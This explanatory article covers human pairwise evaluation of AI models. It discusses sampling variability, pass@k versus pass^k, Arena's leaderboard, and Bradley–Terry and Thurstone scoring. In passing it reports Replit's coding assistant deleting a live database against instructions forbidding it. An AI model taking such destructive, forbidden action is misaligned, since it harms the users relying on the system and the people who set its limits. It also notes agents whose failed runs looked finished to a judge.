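# Human judgments of AI models whose answers vary in quality, and the limits of pairwise comparison

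## Why a model's answers vary and how people are asked to compare them

In human evaluation of AI models, people read what the models produce and decide which model does better work. This matters most where no answer key exists, as with advice, essays, explanations and software that someone has to use. The usual method is pairwise comparison, in which a person, called the judge, sees one answer from each of two models and picks the better one. An organization then turns many of these choices into a ranking.

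An answer here is one output that a model produces for one prompt, the request a user types in. An unchanged model can give a good answer to a prompt one day and a poor answer to the same prompt the next. A judge comparing two models therefore has to infer the quality of all the answers each model might give from the single answer each gave.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A 500-token answer takes 500 draws, each of which depends on all the earlier ones.

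A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens. If zᵢ is the raw score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the capital of Australia, and at a temperature of 1 it gives Canberra a probability of 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the same raw scores yield about 78%, 20% and 2%. At 2, they yield about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches 0, Canberra's probability approaches 100%, and at 0 the software always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for reading model outputs closely, includes a mode that runs one prompt at six temperatures from 0 to 2, so that a reader can see the text use less probable words as the temperature rises.

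A low temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the model's top token had been Sydney, a temperature of 0 would have produced the same mistake on every try.

Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, attribute this to hardware, since graphics processors split the arithmetic across parallel units and handle requests in batches. Computers round as they add, so adding numbers in a different order can slightly change a token's score. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that can be enough to change which one the model picks. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced different texts for identical prompts at a temperature of 0, with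 an average word overlap of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the same set of words. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

Two differently worded answers can both be right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gets closer to what a judge cares about by counting how often two answers to the same question differ in correctness. Under greedy decoding, reruns of one wording differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. At a temperature of 0.7, answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in 6.6% of repeated samples on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning, the figure rose to 17.2%. Users often rephrase their questions, so they see more variation than someone who resends the same prompt.

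Agents add to all this. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it writes a command, a program executes the command, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next command. One unusual draw early on can send the agent to a different file or a different plan, and everything after that responds to the new situation. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of leaving the path that an earlier run took. Over 50 steps the chance of leaving it at least once is 39%, and over 200 steps it is 87%. The outside world also shifts between runs, since websites change and programs time out. Some of these departures do no harm, and an agent can often notice a wrong turn and recover. But two long runs from the same prompt will seldom match step for step, and one may finish the job while the other does not. (The result of one run counts as one answer in what follows.)

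### Quality as a distribution

A model's answers to the same prompt vary in quality. Its quality distribution is how often it produces answers at each level of quality. For example, two models might each answer the same prompt ten times, with a judge scoring every answer from 0 to 10.

| | Scores of ten answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7, 7, 6, 7, 8, 7, 7, 6, 8, 7 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
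| Model B | 9, 9, 2, 9, 8, 9, 3, 9, 10, 2 | 7.0 | 3.1 |

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from the mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. For Model A the squared distances add up to 4, so the standard deviation is √(4/10), or about 0.6. For Model B they add up to 96, which gives about 3.1. Both models have a mean of 7, although none of Model B's answers scored 7.

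The size of the spread depends on the task and on what one measures. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten versions of the prompt and collected 100 answers from each model for each version. An AI judge scored each idea for originality. Differences between models accounted for 41% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in originality, and differences between prompts accounted for 36%. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt accounted for 11%, and the rest came from differences in how particular models responded to particular prompts. For the number of ideas per answer, repeated runs accounted for 34% of the variance.

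The 11% probably understates the variation a reader would notice between single ideas, because each originality score was already an average over all the ideas in an answer. The shares also depend on which prompts were used. One of the ten prompts told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, which was bound to increase the prompts' share.

Models differ in how much their answers vary, as well as in their average quality. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models predicted how survey respondents would answer, ten times per respondent, at a temperature of 0.2. On one survey about vaccines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost perfectly consistent across repeated predictions, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.4-mini scored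 0.60.

A model's total score on a test can stay nearly the same from run to run even when its answers to some questions vary. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave several models a whole project management test five times each, and the standard deviation of their total scores was never above 0.6 percentage points. This seems to suggest that the models' answers vary little, but a similar figure can come from a model that is unreliable on a tenth of the questions. Suppose a model gets the same result every time on 900 of a test's 1,000 questions and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 100 correctly. If its results on those 100 are independent, its total score has a standard deviation of 5 questions, or half a percentage point.

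### The procedure of a pairwise evaluation

*Which Prompts Make The Difference* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical evaluation with hired judges. The researchers chose 100 prompts at random from each of several collections, which covered casual conversation, common-sense questions, sentence writing and questions designed to mislead. Each model wrote one answer to each prompt, using the settings its makers recommended, so the Flan-T5 models ran at a temperature of 0 while others ran at 0.7 or 1. Some pairings therefore compared a nearly fixed answer with a randomly sampled one.

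Next the researchers paired the answers and showed them to judges as option A and option B, assigning the positions at random so that a judge's habit of preferring the first option would not favor one model. The judges chose the answer they preferred or declared a tie, following guidelines on whether the answer did the task, had correct grammar, made sense, and read naturally. Up to ten people contributed to each comparison of two models. Finally the researchers combined the verdicts into a score for each model.

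The simplest such score is the win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, with each tie counting as half a win. With more than two models, evaluators commonly fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one strength score. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other.

### Arena, the public voting leaderboard

The best-known evaluation of this kind uses members of the public as judges. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It had gathered about 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

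*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site chooses two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting, and has four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count toward the official ranking, and the site draws a new pair of models after every vote. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs". They get no list of criteria like the one Boubdir and colleagues gave their judges.

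On June 10, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (2026) covered 366 models and was based on 6,820,793 votes. By November 18, it listed 422 models and 9,191,536 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place at 1,526 points, five ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Part of the growth in votes may come from a rule change: since March 2026, the site has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), votes from these comparisons began to count in May, and the company planned to add the earlier ones over the following month. These votes involve longer and harder prompts than the rest, so the change also altered what the leaderboard measures.

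Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers and other firms, so some of the companies it ranks are potential customers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported annualized revenue of $100 million from that service. Developers can also test several unreleased variants on Arena under code names and put on the public board only a model that they go on to release.

Other groups have applied the format to specialized work. *DSArena* (2026) uses blind voting for data analysis, where an agent cleans the data, builds a statistical model and writes a report, and the judge compares two finished reports. Arena's own agent leaderboard, opened in June 2026, also uses data on how users behave, such as whether they download the files an agent made or tell it to try again.

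### Why comparison in pairs became the standard

Boubdir and colleagues trace pairwise comparison to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who worked out in the 1920s how to build a scale from judgments of which of two things is greater. Its main attraction is that relative judgments are easier to make than absolute ones. A judge who scores essays out of 10 must decide what a 7 looks like and hold to that standard through the next hundred essays, and another judge may settle on a different standard. Neither judge needs a scale to say which of two essays is better. According to Boubdir and colleagues, pairwise judgments are commonly seen as less subjective and more consistent for this reason.

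Pairwise comparison is also attractive because nobody has to write a reference answer first. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, from research on translation and summarization, count the words that an output shares with a reference text. That works badly when good answers can be worded very differently. One prompt in Boubdir and colleagues' paper asks for a sentence containing the words "jump", "pool" and "swimsuit". One model wrote about a girl jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the other warned against jumping in without one. Both sentences are fine, though they have little in common beyond the required words. For a similar prompt with "kitchen", "sit" and "table", one model wrote about a man sitting at a table and the other about the kitchen sitting there, and a person can choose between those sentences without a reference text.

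### Two answers, two distributions

The judge only has to compare two texts, which makes the task easy. The organization then reports that one model is better than another. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* lists as one merit of Arena's data that many of the models are fixed versions, which stay the same over months of voting. However, the answers voters see are newly generated each time.

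In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), practitioners who build products on these models reported that one output can give a misleading impression of a model. One practitioner, who did not yet have programming access to a model, recruited her husband and a graduate student to enter prompts by hand hundreds of times so that she could see rare behavior. Another complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B".

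A judge who compares the two models in the table sees one answer from each. Seven times in ten, Model B's answer will be worth 8 or more, and the judge will probably think well of Model B. The other three times, it will be worth 3 or less. In either case, the judge may be entirely right about the two answers but can't tell from them whether Model B's answer was typical.

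## Deciding what "better" means when quality varies

An evaluator who knew the quality distributions of two models' answers almost exactly might still be unable to say which model was better, because one can have the higher average while the other writes the better answer most of the time. The evaluator has to choose what to compare, and the right choice depends on how people will use the answers.

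### A steady model and an erratic one

Suppose judges can score any answer from 0 to 100. A steady model always scores 65. An erratic model scores 70 nine times in ten and fails completely the rest of the time, scoring 0.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65 | 63 |
| Chance of winning a comparison | 10% | 90% |
| Average worst score in eight tries | 65 | 30 |
| Average best score in eight tries | 65 | 70 |
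| Chance that all eight answers score at least 50 | 100% | 43% |

The erratic model's mean is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 0 = 63, two points below the steady model's. Yet it wins 90% of pairwise comparisons, because a vote records which answer was better but not by how much.

A model's floor and ceiling are the quality of its worst and best answers over repeated tries. They mean little unless the evaluator also reports the number of tries, because more tries make an extreme answer more likely. The erratic model has a 19% chance of scoring zero at least once in two tries, 57% in eight and 88% in twenty. The steady model's floor and ceiling are both 65 however many times it runs.

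For many jobs, whether an answer is good enough to use matters more than its exact score. If a score of 50 is good enough, all of the steady model's answers are acceptable and so are 90% of the erratic model's, but the chance that eight answers from the erratic model are all acceptable is only 0.9⁸, or 43%. The comparison depends heavily on this threshold. At 68, the steady model would never produce an acceptable answer.

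### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

AI researchers use two measures for repeated tries at a task that a model either passes or fails. If p is the chance of passing on a single try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If each try independently succeeds with probability p = 0.9, then pass@8 is 99.999999% and pass^8 is 43%. With pass-or-fail scoring, pass@k describes the ceiling, because the best of k answers passes if any of them does, and pass^k describes the floor, because the worst passes only if all of them do.

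*τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts. Programmers already used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for code generation, where automatic tests can pick the working program out of a batch of failures. A customer who receives the wrong refund doesn't benefit from the agent getting it right in other attempts.

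Both formulas assume that the tries are independent and have the same chance of success, a condition that *Beyond pass@1* (2026) states when it derives pᵏ. This assumption is often reasonable for reruns of one prompt, but not for a whole test, because some prompts are harder than others. For example, one model might pass each of 100 prompts 90% of the time, while another always passes 90 of them and always fails the other ten. Both have a single-try success rate of 90%, but the first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second has a pass^8 of 90%. Evaluators therefore need to calculate pass^k for each prompt and then average the results.

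They also have to estimate p from a limited number of runs, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased result. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this consistently underestimates pass@k. It overestimates pass^k. If an evaluator ran the erratic model ten times and raised its observed success rate to the eighth power, the result would average 55% over many such evaluations, against a true value of 43%. *τ-bench* avoids the bias by calculating the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate for k = 8 is 20%, because a random set of eight leaves out the one failure a fifth of the time.

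### Matching the measure to the use

A person who asks for several drafts and keeps one cares mostly about how good the best draft is. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, made this argument about groups of people inventing products. They wrote that most organizations would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 merely good ones, while a manufacturer would prefer the reverse. The expected quality of the best idea rises with the number of ideas, their average quality and their spread in quality. A large spread can therefore help someone who keeps only the best draft.

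However, someone has to recognize the best idea, and Girotra and colleagues found that the groups in their experiment were weak at this. The same condition should apply to a person choosing among AI drafts. Suppose a writer asks the erratic model for two drafts. Both are good 81% of the time, both are bad 1% of the time, and one is good and the other bad 18% of the time. A writer who always spots the better draft averages 69.3. A writer who picks at random averages 63 and would have done better with the steady model. To match the steady model, the writer has to choose correctly in about two-thirds of the mixed cases. That is easy if the bad draft is obviously worthless, but harder if its flaw is difficult to notice, such as an invented statistic in the fourth paragraph.

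Even the worst results of an agent that works unattended need to be acceptable, because nobody checks them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that help a person from agents that replace one. A programmer who reviews an assistant's code before using it can catch its mistakes, which helps explain why coding assistants spread despite their errors. An unattended agent's output is the final action. By their reasoning, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise recommends pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed) where users expect the same behavior every time.

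In casual chat, a person usually reads one answer and can ask again if it is poor, so average quality and win probability are both reasonable guides. If failures are obvious and retrying takes no effort, the erratic model may be the better choice, since a user who discards its zero-scoring answers gets a 70 after 1.1 tries on average. This no longer holds when wrong answers look right, because the user can't tell which ones to discard.

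### Measuring the floor on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 such questions and three close variants of each, for example by renaming things or changing the layout of an image. They collected six answers from every model to each of the 544 prompts, and an automated judge checked them against reference answers. They then calculated the chance that a model would answer a question and its three variants correctly four times each, 16 right answers in all.

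The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. On average, they got all 16 tries right for 86% of the question families, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five scored 100% on getting at least one of the 16 tries right, so that measure could not distinguish them. Requiring all 16 to be right also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

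Some of this drop is expected, because even a model that rarely errs is more likely to fail at least once in 16 tries than in one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try success rate of 97.8% had applied independently to every try, it would have succeeded on all 16 only 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors clustered on a few prompts, which it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and half from prompts that it failed on only some tries.

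Rerunning one wording would have missed many of these failures. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly on every try. An evaluator who tested only one of those three would have concluded that the model was completely reliable on that kind of question.

A model's worst-case performance can also improve while its best-case performance stays the same. When Kelly and colleagues had Gemini 4 Carbon reason more before answering, its single-try accuracy rose from 90.9% to 95.6%, and its score for getting all 16 tries right rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. Its chance of at least one right answer was 100% at both settings.

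The 86% comes from a test that concentrates on known weak spots, especially in reading images, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. It therefore doesn't estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. There is also no comparable human figure. Four people tried each original question once, without tools, and were right 91% of the time on the final set, but nobody asked them to answer four versions four times each.

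### Agents that repeat the same task

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or upgrading an employee's access to an internal system. Each model tried each task 20 times, starting from the same records, while another model played the customer or employee. A program compared the final database with the correct one. A run failed if the tested model left a record wrong or missing, or changed something it should have left alone.

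| | Success on a single run | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |

GPT-5.4's success rate on a single run was seven percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, and it passed 102 more tasks at least once in 20 attempts. But GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 attempts on 103 more tasks than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-6 Astra's results were close to all-or-nothing. It passed all 20 attempts on 46% of tasks and failed all 20 on 147 tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4. If its 58.3% success rate had applied equally to every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on about one task in 50,000.

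A company could use that pattern well if it can find out which tasks the agent handles, assign those to the agent and give the rest to staff. GPT-5.4 succeeds on a wider range of tasks, but for many of them the company would have to check every run, which takes some work. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models and found that in 67% of them the agent had made at least one change, finished normally and received no explicit error from the last tool it used. A judge who read only the agent's closing message might well accept many of these runs.

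The results depend on the test setup as well as the agent, because the simulated customer's wording varied between runs and the researchers counted technical errors as failures. Even so, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap between occasional and dependable success. It repeated 50 tasks, and agents passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. Most of the variation came from a minority of tasks. The median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 across repeats, compared with 0.350 for the tasks whose results varied.

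Consistency alone doesn't measure quality. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with 15 models and scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of passing. An agent that passes half the time scores 0, one that passes 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that always passes scores 1, but so does one that always fails. The study found only modest consistency even in recent models, but a buyer would also need to know the success rate.

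### Whether the mean can settle the question

There is a good case for comparing models by their average quality. If the scores reflect how much each answer is worth, the mean determines how much value a user gets over many uses. A thousand answers from the steady model are worth 65,000 points, and a thousand from the erratic one about 63,000. The mean also reflects how bad each failure is, while pass^k treats all answers below the line alike. It is easier to estimate too, because an evaluator can collect one answer to each of many prompts, whereas pass^k requires repeated runs of the same prompt. Even *τ-bench* mainly compares agents by their average single-try success rate.

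This case depends on having a scale whose steps are equal in value, and human ratings may not provide one. Averaging ratings on a typical five-point scale assumes that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 5. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) argues that nobody can verify this assumption and that averaging such ratings can reverse a judge's true preference between two systems. It cites a review of 38 papers that used these scales, in which 31 treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so.

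The order of the two example models can easily flip depending on how a judge assigns ratings. Suppose a judge gives the steady model's answers a 4, the erratic model's good answers a 5 and its failures a 1. The erratic model then averages 4.6, above the steady model's 4. If the judge instead sees no real difference between a 65 and a 70 and gives both a 4, the erratic model averages 3.7, below the steady model. Both ways of rating are sensible and consistent with the order of the original scores.

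The result also depends on how bad a failure is. If the erratic model's failures were worth 20 points, the two means would be equal, and if they were worth 30, the erratic model would lead by one point. A scale that stops at 0 gives a destructive answer the same score as a useless one. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the erratic model's failures were like that and scored −500, its mean would drop to 13.

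If the scores include the harm from failures, comparing averages works for losses that a business can price and absorb, such as an occasional mistaken refund. It works less well when a single failure would make people stop using the system, because they would never get the good answers that were supposed to make up for it. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement. An average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They suggest that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent has to meet before it does real work. A buyer could then use average quality to choose among the agents that qualify.

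## What a pairwise win rate records and what it discards

The erratic model in the last section wins 90% of its comparisons with the steady model, although its average score is two points lower. Both results come from the same pairs of answers. The win rate records only which answer in each pair is better, while the difference in average scores also depends on how much better it is.

### Wins and margins

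Let D be the quality of a random answer from model A minus the quality of a random answer from model B. The difference between the models' means is the average of D over all such pairs, written E[D]. The win probability uses a cruder version of D, in which every positive gap becomes +1, every negative gap becomes −1 and a tie stays at 0:

difference in means = E[D]

win probability = ½ + ½ × E[sign(D)]

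If the erratic model is A and the steady model is B, D is +5 nine times in ten and −65 the rest of the time. The average of D is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 65 = −2. The average of its sign is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which gives a win probability of 90%.

Leaving ties aside, a model that wins with probability p has the lower mean whenever its average margin of defeat is more than p/(1 − p) times its average margin of victory. If it wins 90% of the time, its defeats must be more than nine times as large as its victories, and the erratic model's are 13 times as large. If it wins 55% of the time, they only need to be more than about 1.22 times as large. A much smaller imbalance can therefore produce a reversal between two closely matched models, which are the ones people most want a ranking to separate.

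Collecting more votes would measure the erratic model's 90% win rate more precisely but would add no information about margins. The win rate would stay at 90% if the model's failures became destructive and scored −500 instead of 0, or if its good answers improved from 70 to 100, raising its mean to 90.

The same property gives win rates an advantage over average human ratings, because a win rate doesn't depend on every step of the scale being worth the same. Relabeling the scores leaves every win and loss unchanged as long as the scores stay in the same order.

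### From win rates to Elo points

Leaderboards often report scores on a scale that comes from the Elo rating system in chess. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the usual conversion:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A's lead over B (A's score minus B's) is 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), where p is A's win probability.

| Lead in Elo points | Win probability |
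|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 382 | 90% |

The erratic model's 90% win rate gives it a lead of 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 382 points, even though its average is lower. The top two models on Arena's November leaderboard were five points apart, which on this scale would mean that the leader wins 50.7% of the time.

### Thurstone's law and unequal spreads

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone described a method of building a scale from comparisons that allowed for spread in how a person perceives each item. He observed that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions doesn't always give the same verdict, and concluded that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a most common value. The standard deviation of this fluctuation can differ between specimens, because some are harder to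 judge than others.

Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, write out the law in modern notation. Suppose the qualities of A and B each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with means μA and μB and standard deviations σA and σB. If the two are independent, their difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². A wins whenever the difference is positive, so

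P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean.

Thurstone's specimens stayed the same, and only the judges' perception of them varied. An AI model's answers vary too, so its σ has to cover both the variation among its answers and the variation in how people perceive each one. The arithmetic is the same as long as the combined variation is roughly normal.

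Suppose model A has a mean of 62 and model B has a mean of 60.

| Spread of A | Spread of B | Chance that A wins | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 92% | 427 |
| 5 | 5 | 61% | 79 |
| 15 | 5 | 55% | 35 |
| 15 | 15 | 54% | 26 |

The same two-point difference in average quality can therefore appear as a lead of 26 or 427 points. A large lead can mean that one model is much better, or that it is slightly better and both are very consistent.

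When the two qualities rise and fall together, the full law also subtracts 2ρσAσB under the square root, where ρ is the correlation between them. Thurstone's example was a judge in a generous mood, who sees more merit in both specimens. With AI models, a difficult prompt could similarly lower the quality of both answers. If both spreads are 5 and ρ is 0.5, A's chance of winning rises from 61% to 66%.

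In every row of the table, the model with the higher mean wins more than half the time. This always holds under the law, because A's win rate exceeds 50% exactly when μA exceeds μB. A larger spread can shrink a lead but can't reverse it. A reversal like the erratic model's requires a lopsided distribution, in which most answers are slightly better than average and a few are far worse. A capable model that occasionally fails badly could plausibly have such a distribution, which the normal curve describes poorly.

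Even without a reversal, unequal spreads can distort the distances between models. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens, each one and a half times as ambiguous as the one below it. Judges prefer the second to the first 71% of the time, and the third to the second equally often. Both gaps would be 156 Elo points, but the upper gap in perceived excellence is one and a half times the lower one.

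He also described the opposite case, where equal gaps in mean quality lead to unequal win rates. Suppose two AI models both have a mean of 70, one with a spread of 5 and the other with a spread of 15, and a weaker model has a mean of 60 and a spread of 5. The consistent model beats the weaker one 92% of the time, but the variable model beats it only 74% of the time. The two better models each win half the time against each other.

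If the third model has a mean of 80 instead of 60, the consistent model beats it 8% of the time and the variable model beats it 26%. A wide spread makes a model win less often against weaker opponents and more often against stronger ones. When Elo scores are fitted to equal numbers of comparisons among the three models, the consistent model scores 50 points above the variable one if the third model is weak and 50 points below if it is strong. The two have the same mean and tie head to head, so their order depends entirely on which other models are included.

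### How the Bradley–Terry model leaves spread out

Thurstone set out five versions of his law, and the later ones rest on more assumptions. Case III treats the qualities as uncorrelated but lets every item keep its own spread. Case V gives every item the same spread, σ, and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (σ√2))

Since σ is now the same for every pair, it only sets the unit of the scale and does not need to be estimated. Thurstone considered this assumption good enough for rough measurement but warned that it "should not be made without experimental test". His later paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* describes a way to estimate the spreads and decide between Case III and Case V.

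The Bradley–Terry model makes a similar simplification. It gives each item a positive strength π, and

P(A beats B) = πA / (πA + πB)

The Elo score is 400 × log₁₀(π), plus any constant the ranking's owner adds to put the scores in a familiar range. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

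One derivation of the Bradley–Terry model that Hamilton and colleagues describe starts from Thurstone's idea that an item's quality fluctuates. Suppose each item's quality follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, and all the items share one scale parameter s. The result is the Bradley–Terry model, with each item's strength given by π = exp(μ/s), where μ is the location of its distribution. Because s is shared, an AI model's strength depends only on its mean quality. There is no separate parameter for variability, so an unusually variable model's extra variability raises or lowers its estimated strength, depending on its opponents. Switching to Thurstone's Case V makes little difference, since it also assumes equal spreads, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar results.

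The Bradley–Terry model also implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B beats C 70% of the time (2.33 to 1), then A must beat C 78% of the time (3.5 to 1). Real results may not follow this rule. Under it, two models that tie with each other should do equally well against a third, but the consistent and variable models in the example tie with each other and do not.

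For a given schedule of comparisons, the fitted scores depend only on each model's total wins. Hamilton and colleagues derive the statistical model from this property alone. Suppose three AI models, A, B and C, are compared 100 times per pair, and A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each has 100 wins and 100 losses, so all three get the same score. They would also get the same score if every pair had split its comparisons 50–50.

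The win rates between each pair of models contain some information about how much each model's answers vary in quality, which the final scores omit. With four or more items, Thurstone had enough pairs to estimate a separate spread for each item. An evaluator could do the same for AI models, but the estimates would depend on assuming that quality follows a normal curve. Repeated scoring of each model's answers would measure the spread directly.

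The margin of error beside a model's score doesn't show how much the quality of its output varies. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks image generators by their estimated rating minus three times its uncertainty, which penalizes models with few comparisons. That uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate, while the variation in a model's output stays the same. The leaderboard also uses Thurstone's formula with a mean and variance for each image, but the variance comes from an automated judge scoring the same image several times, so it measures how much the judge's scores vary, not how much the generator's images vary in quality.

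### Cycles without any mistakes

Ranking models by one score assumes that if model A usually beats model B, and B usually beats model C, then A usually beats C. This assumption can fail even when judges make no mistakes. Suppose A, B and C each have three equally likely answers to a prompt.

| | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Second model | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Third model | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

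There are nine equally likely pairings of an answer from the first model with an answer from the second. The first model wins five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat the 1 and its 9 beats all three of the second model's answers. The second model beats the third in five of nine pairings, because its 6 beats the 3 and the 5 and its 8 beats all three answers. The third model beats the first in five of nine pairings, because its 3 beats the 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat the 2 and the 4.

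When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, which happens to match their means. Otherwise, the ranking depends partly on how often each pair is compared. If a site compared the first and second models three times as often as either other pair, the first would finish about 22 Elo points ahead of the second and about 11 ahead of the third, even though it usually loses to the third.

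Models in a cycle can have different means. Four models can form a cycle in which each has a two-thirds chance of beating the next. In the best-known example, one model always scores 3, and another scores 4 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. The second wins two-thirds of their comparisons despite its lower mean of 2.7, for the same reason that the erratic model beats the steady one.

Games provide evidence that real contests can break the rule that one ranking governs every match. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) studied professional matches of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players choose among many kinds of combat units. In the version of their statistical model that predicted results best, more than 70% of the groups of three players broke the rule. For example, a player might have a better chance against the stronger of two opponents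 than against the weaker one. Breaking the rule doesn't always produce a full cycle, and these results don't show how often AI models with different strengths behave this way.

### Cycles from inconsistent or divided judges

In the cycle above, a judge who saw one answer from each model could always rank the three answers. The cycle appears only in the pooled results of many comparisons of different answers. A judge can also produce a cycle from three fixed answers by preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

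Xu and colleagues found such cycles among automated judges. They took one answer per instruction from each of three models, so variation in the answers couldn't have been the cause. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of the instructions, depending on which models it compared. These cycles were most common when all three models were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Part of the problem was position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the pair.

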